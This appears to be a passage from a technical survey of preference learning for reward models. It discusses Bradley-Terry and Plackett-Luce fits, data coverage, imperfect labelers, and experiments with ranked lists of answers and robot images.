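When labelers disagree about goals, their preferences can cancel out completely. Suppose half the labelers give answers A, B and C the rewards 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50-50, so a single reward fitted to these comparisons rates all three answers equally.

Full rankings show the split, because the orders A, B, C and C, B, A each occur 38% of the time, compared with 17% if everyone were indifferent. *MoPLEx* (2026) fits a mixture of Plackett-Luce models to such data and assigns each ranking to the group most likely to have produced it. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with four answers per prompt, ranking accuracy improved by 15.2% relative to the baselines. The bound for a single θ doesn't include this advantage of longer lists.

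### What a fitted reward converges to

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when data don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, a Bradley-Terry fit converges to the closest Bradley-Terry model in KL divergence, weighted by how often each pair appears. So changing which pairs people compare can change the fitted reward, even with unlimited data.

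In a test on synthetic data, a Bradley-Terry model was distorted in a way that left its closest fit unchanged. After 131,072 comparisons, the fitted reward was about as close to its target as without the distortion, but the predicted preference probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 without it.

When rankings do follow the model, the amount of data their guarantee requires depends on the margin and the connectivity. The margin is the difference in reward between two answers, and the learner orders them correctly if its error is smaller than the margin. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter in the test data. For a linear reward, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, so it depends on the worst-covered direction, whereas the coverage coefficient Λ depends only on the direction of the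 best answer.

Pukdee and colleagues also fitted a linear reward to frozen features from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. They used 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested every reward on UltraFeedback, with labels from an existing reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
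| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but outperforms the two safety-focused datasets, which is consistent with its higher connectivity. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. The datasets also differ in who labeled them and by what standard, which affects agreement with the test labels.

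### Several imperfect sources

Developers often combine labels from several people, or from people and reward models. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives one pairwise label from each of M sources in every round. Each source's preference probabilities may deviate from an ideal judge's, but by at most ω in total over all T rounds. The loss in a round is the shortfall in the probability that the ideal judge prefers the learner's behaviour to a fixed reference policy's.

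They prove that the total loss is at least of order

max(√(T/M), ω),

up to logarithms. The first term is ordinary sampling noise, which more sources reduce. More sources don't reduce the second term.

Suppose one of two policies is better by Δ, and every source gives preference rates halfway between those for the two possibilities. Each source then deviates by Δ/2 per round, and its labels have the same distribution whichever policy is better. If Δ = 2ω/T, the sources can do this for all T rounds, because each one's deviations total ω. The learner can only guess, so its expected total loss is at least ω in at least one of the two cases. Its final choice is also a guess, with an expected loss of at least ω/T in at least one case.

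With 10,000 rounds and four sources, the two terms are equal at ω = 50, which is an average deviation of half a percentage point per round. If the sources deviate by two percentage points in every round, the average loss can stay at about that level no matter how much data the learner collects.

Shi and colleagues give a method whose total loss is at most of order √(T/M) + ω. It gives less weight to comparisons about which the learner is still very uncertain, because a biased label does the most damage there. They also construct a case where simply pooling all labels leads to a loss of order ω√T. For ω = 10 in the example above, ignoring constants, ω√T is 1,000, while √(T/M) + ω is 60.

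### Longer lists in practice

In the simulations by Lee and colleagues, longer lists reduced the gap, but the simulated labeler followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly. Recent experiments rank the options with reward models or vision-language models, whose errors need not follow Plackett-Luce.

#### Two answers or four, ranked by a reward model

In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 language models on rankings of their own answers. At each step, the current model generated two or four answers to a prompt, and a frozen reward model ranked them. The training used the Plackett-Luce likelihood directly, without fitting a separate reward.

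Wu and colleagues also tried to correct for unreliable rankings by replacing a small share ρ of the loss for the observed ranking with the loss for the ranking that is least likely under the current model. This discourages overconfidence. They show that sorting the answers from lowest to highest score gives the least likely ranking, so there is no need to check all K! orders.

The table shows how often the reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the answer from before this training, and how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's preferred answer. The corrected rows use ρ = 0.02 for the small model and 0.05 for the large one.

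| Model | Answers per list | Correction | Reward model prefers it | GPT-4 prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 | No | 61.7% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | No | 61.7% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 | Yes | 62.9% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | Yes | 64.1% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | No | 67.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | No | 65.6% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | Yes | 69.5% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | Yes | 71.9% | 28.9% |

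Lists of four were no better than pairs without the correction and at most 2.4 percentage points better with it, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to the finer distinctions that the reward model has to make in a longer list.

The experiment tests whether longer lists improve a language model when the ranker has systematic errors. A frozen reward model makes the same mistake every time it ranks the same answers, so its errors don't average out the way Plackett-Luce noise does. The result doesn't show whether human rankings of four answers are more informative than human comparisons of two.

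In a second experiment, on fixed lists of four answers from UltraFeedback, Wu and colleagues corrupted every training ranking in one of two ways and measured how well the 8B model then ordered answers on clean test data. Swapping the two neighbouring answers with the closest scores reduced the share of correctly ordered pairs from about 68% to 66%. Moving a lower-ranked answer to the top reduced it to 55%, and the correction raised this only to 57%.

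#### Robots trained on ranked images

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* tests list length and fitting method together. A simulated robot arm learned to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model from OpenAI, ranked randomly chosen images of the robot's attempts by how much progress they showed on the task. Every training run had 182 iterations of four queries each, whatever the list length. The table gives the average success rate over five runs.

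| Images per query | Fit | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bradley-Terry | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| 3 | Plackett-Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | Rank-breaking | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| 4 | Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| 4 | Rank-breaking | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| 5 | Plackett-Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| 5 | Rank-breaking | 89% | 47% | 7% |

Neither fitting method is consistently better. The largest difference in favour of Plackett-Luce, 26% against 7% for the button with five images, has a p-value of 0.045, which rises to 0.405 after correction for multiple comparisons.

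Five runs were almost certainly too few to detect the difference that theory predicts. Rank-breaking loses only 4% to 8% of the information at these list lengths, while the standard errors of the success rates range from 3 to 22 percentage points.

Longer lists gave no clear benefit, which is more surprising because a ranking of five images should contain as much information as 5.4 separate comparisons. The drawer task left little room for improvement, since a robot trained with the true reward succeeded only 86% of the time. On the other two tasks, the true reward gave 100% and 88%, so the learned rewards were still far from good enough. The vision-language model may have made systematic mistakes that more images couldn't correct. The conclusions are also limited because the experimenters picked tasks where progress is easy to see and found the rankings sensitive to the camera angle.

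#### Keeping only one pair from a long list

Some developers generate N answers and pair the best with the worst or with a random one from the same list. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger N widens the margins in the reward the learner is fitting but lowers connectivity. As N grows, the best answers appear in more of the pairs, and the data contain few comparisons between middling answers.

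In a test with frozen Llama features and a linear reward, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. On synthetic data, the advantage of larger N reversed once there were many pairs. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

The labeler in these experiments always picks the best answer, so the results apply to the less noisy case that the Plackett-Luce bound doesn't cover. Needing only a quarter as many lists as pairs also doesn't necessarily save human time. If a labeler needs a minute for the prompt and a minute for each answer, 2,048 lists of 16 take 580 hours, while 8,192 pairs take 410.

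### When the features change during training

Developers of language models usually train the features φ along with the reward. The lower bound still holds if the network can represent every reward that is linear in the original features and if the available answers still cover those features.

The dimension d is no longer a good measure of difficulty when the developer trains the whole network. For Llama 3.1 8B, d is 4,096 if the developer trains only a linear reward on top of the last hidden layer, but training the whole network adjusts about 8 billion weights. For small adjustments, the reward changes almost linearly with each weight, so we could treat every weight as an entry of θ and set d to 8 billion. But real answers vary in far fewer directions, so putting this number into the bound would greatly exaggerate the data required. The linear bound describes how hard it is to fit the last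 layer once the features are fixed, and doesn't include the data needed to learn the features.

Fixing the features also limits which preferences a linear reward can represent. Suppose people like answers of medium length, and length is the only relevant feature. A linear reward can only favour longer or shorter answers, however many rankings are collected. Training the network could produce a feature that measures distance from the ideal length, but the learner would have to find this feature from the same rankings.

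Some of the recent theory goes beyond linear rewards. Connectivity is defined for any class of reward functions, and the guarantee by Pukdee and colleagues replaces d with a general measure of how flexible the class is. Sawarni and colleagues extend their guarantees for response times to neural networks. These results are upper bounds on the error, so they don't show the minimum number of comparisons that a network with trainable features needs.

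In both papers by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, the tests on real preference data match the setting of the linear bound because they use a frozen language model with a linear reward. Wu and colleagues prove their theorems for scores that are linear in fixed features, but the Qwen3 models in their experiments learn their own features.

A developer can apply the linear theory to a trained network by splitting the rankings in half. The developer trains the whole network on the first half, freezes it, and then uses the second half to fit a new last layer and estimate that layer's error. The features count as fixed for this second fit because they were learned without the second half, and d is the width of the last layer. The error estimate still leaves out any part of people's preferences that the frozen features can't express.
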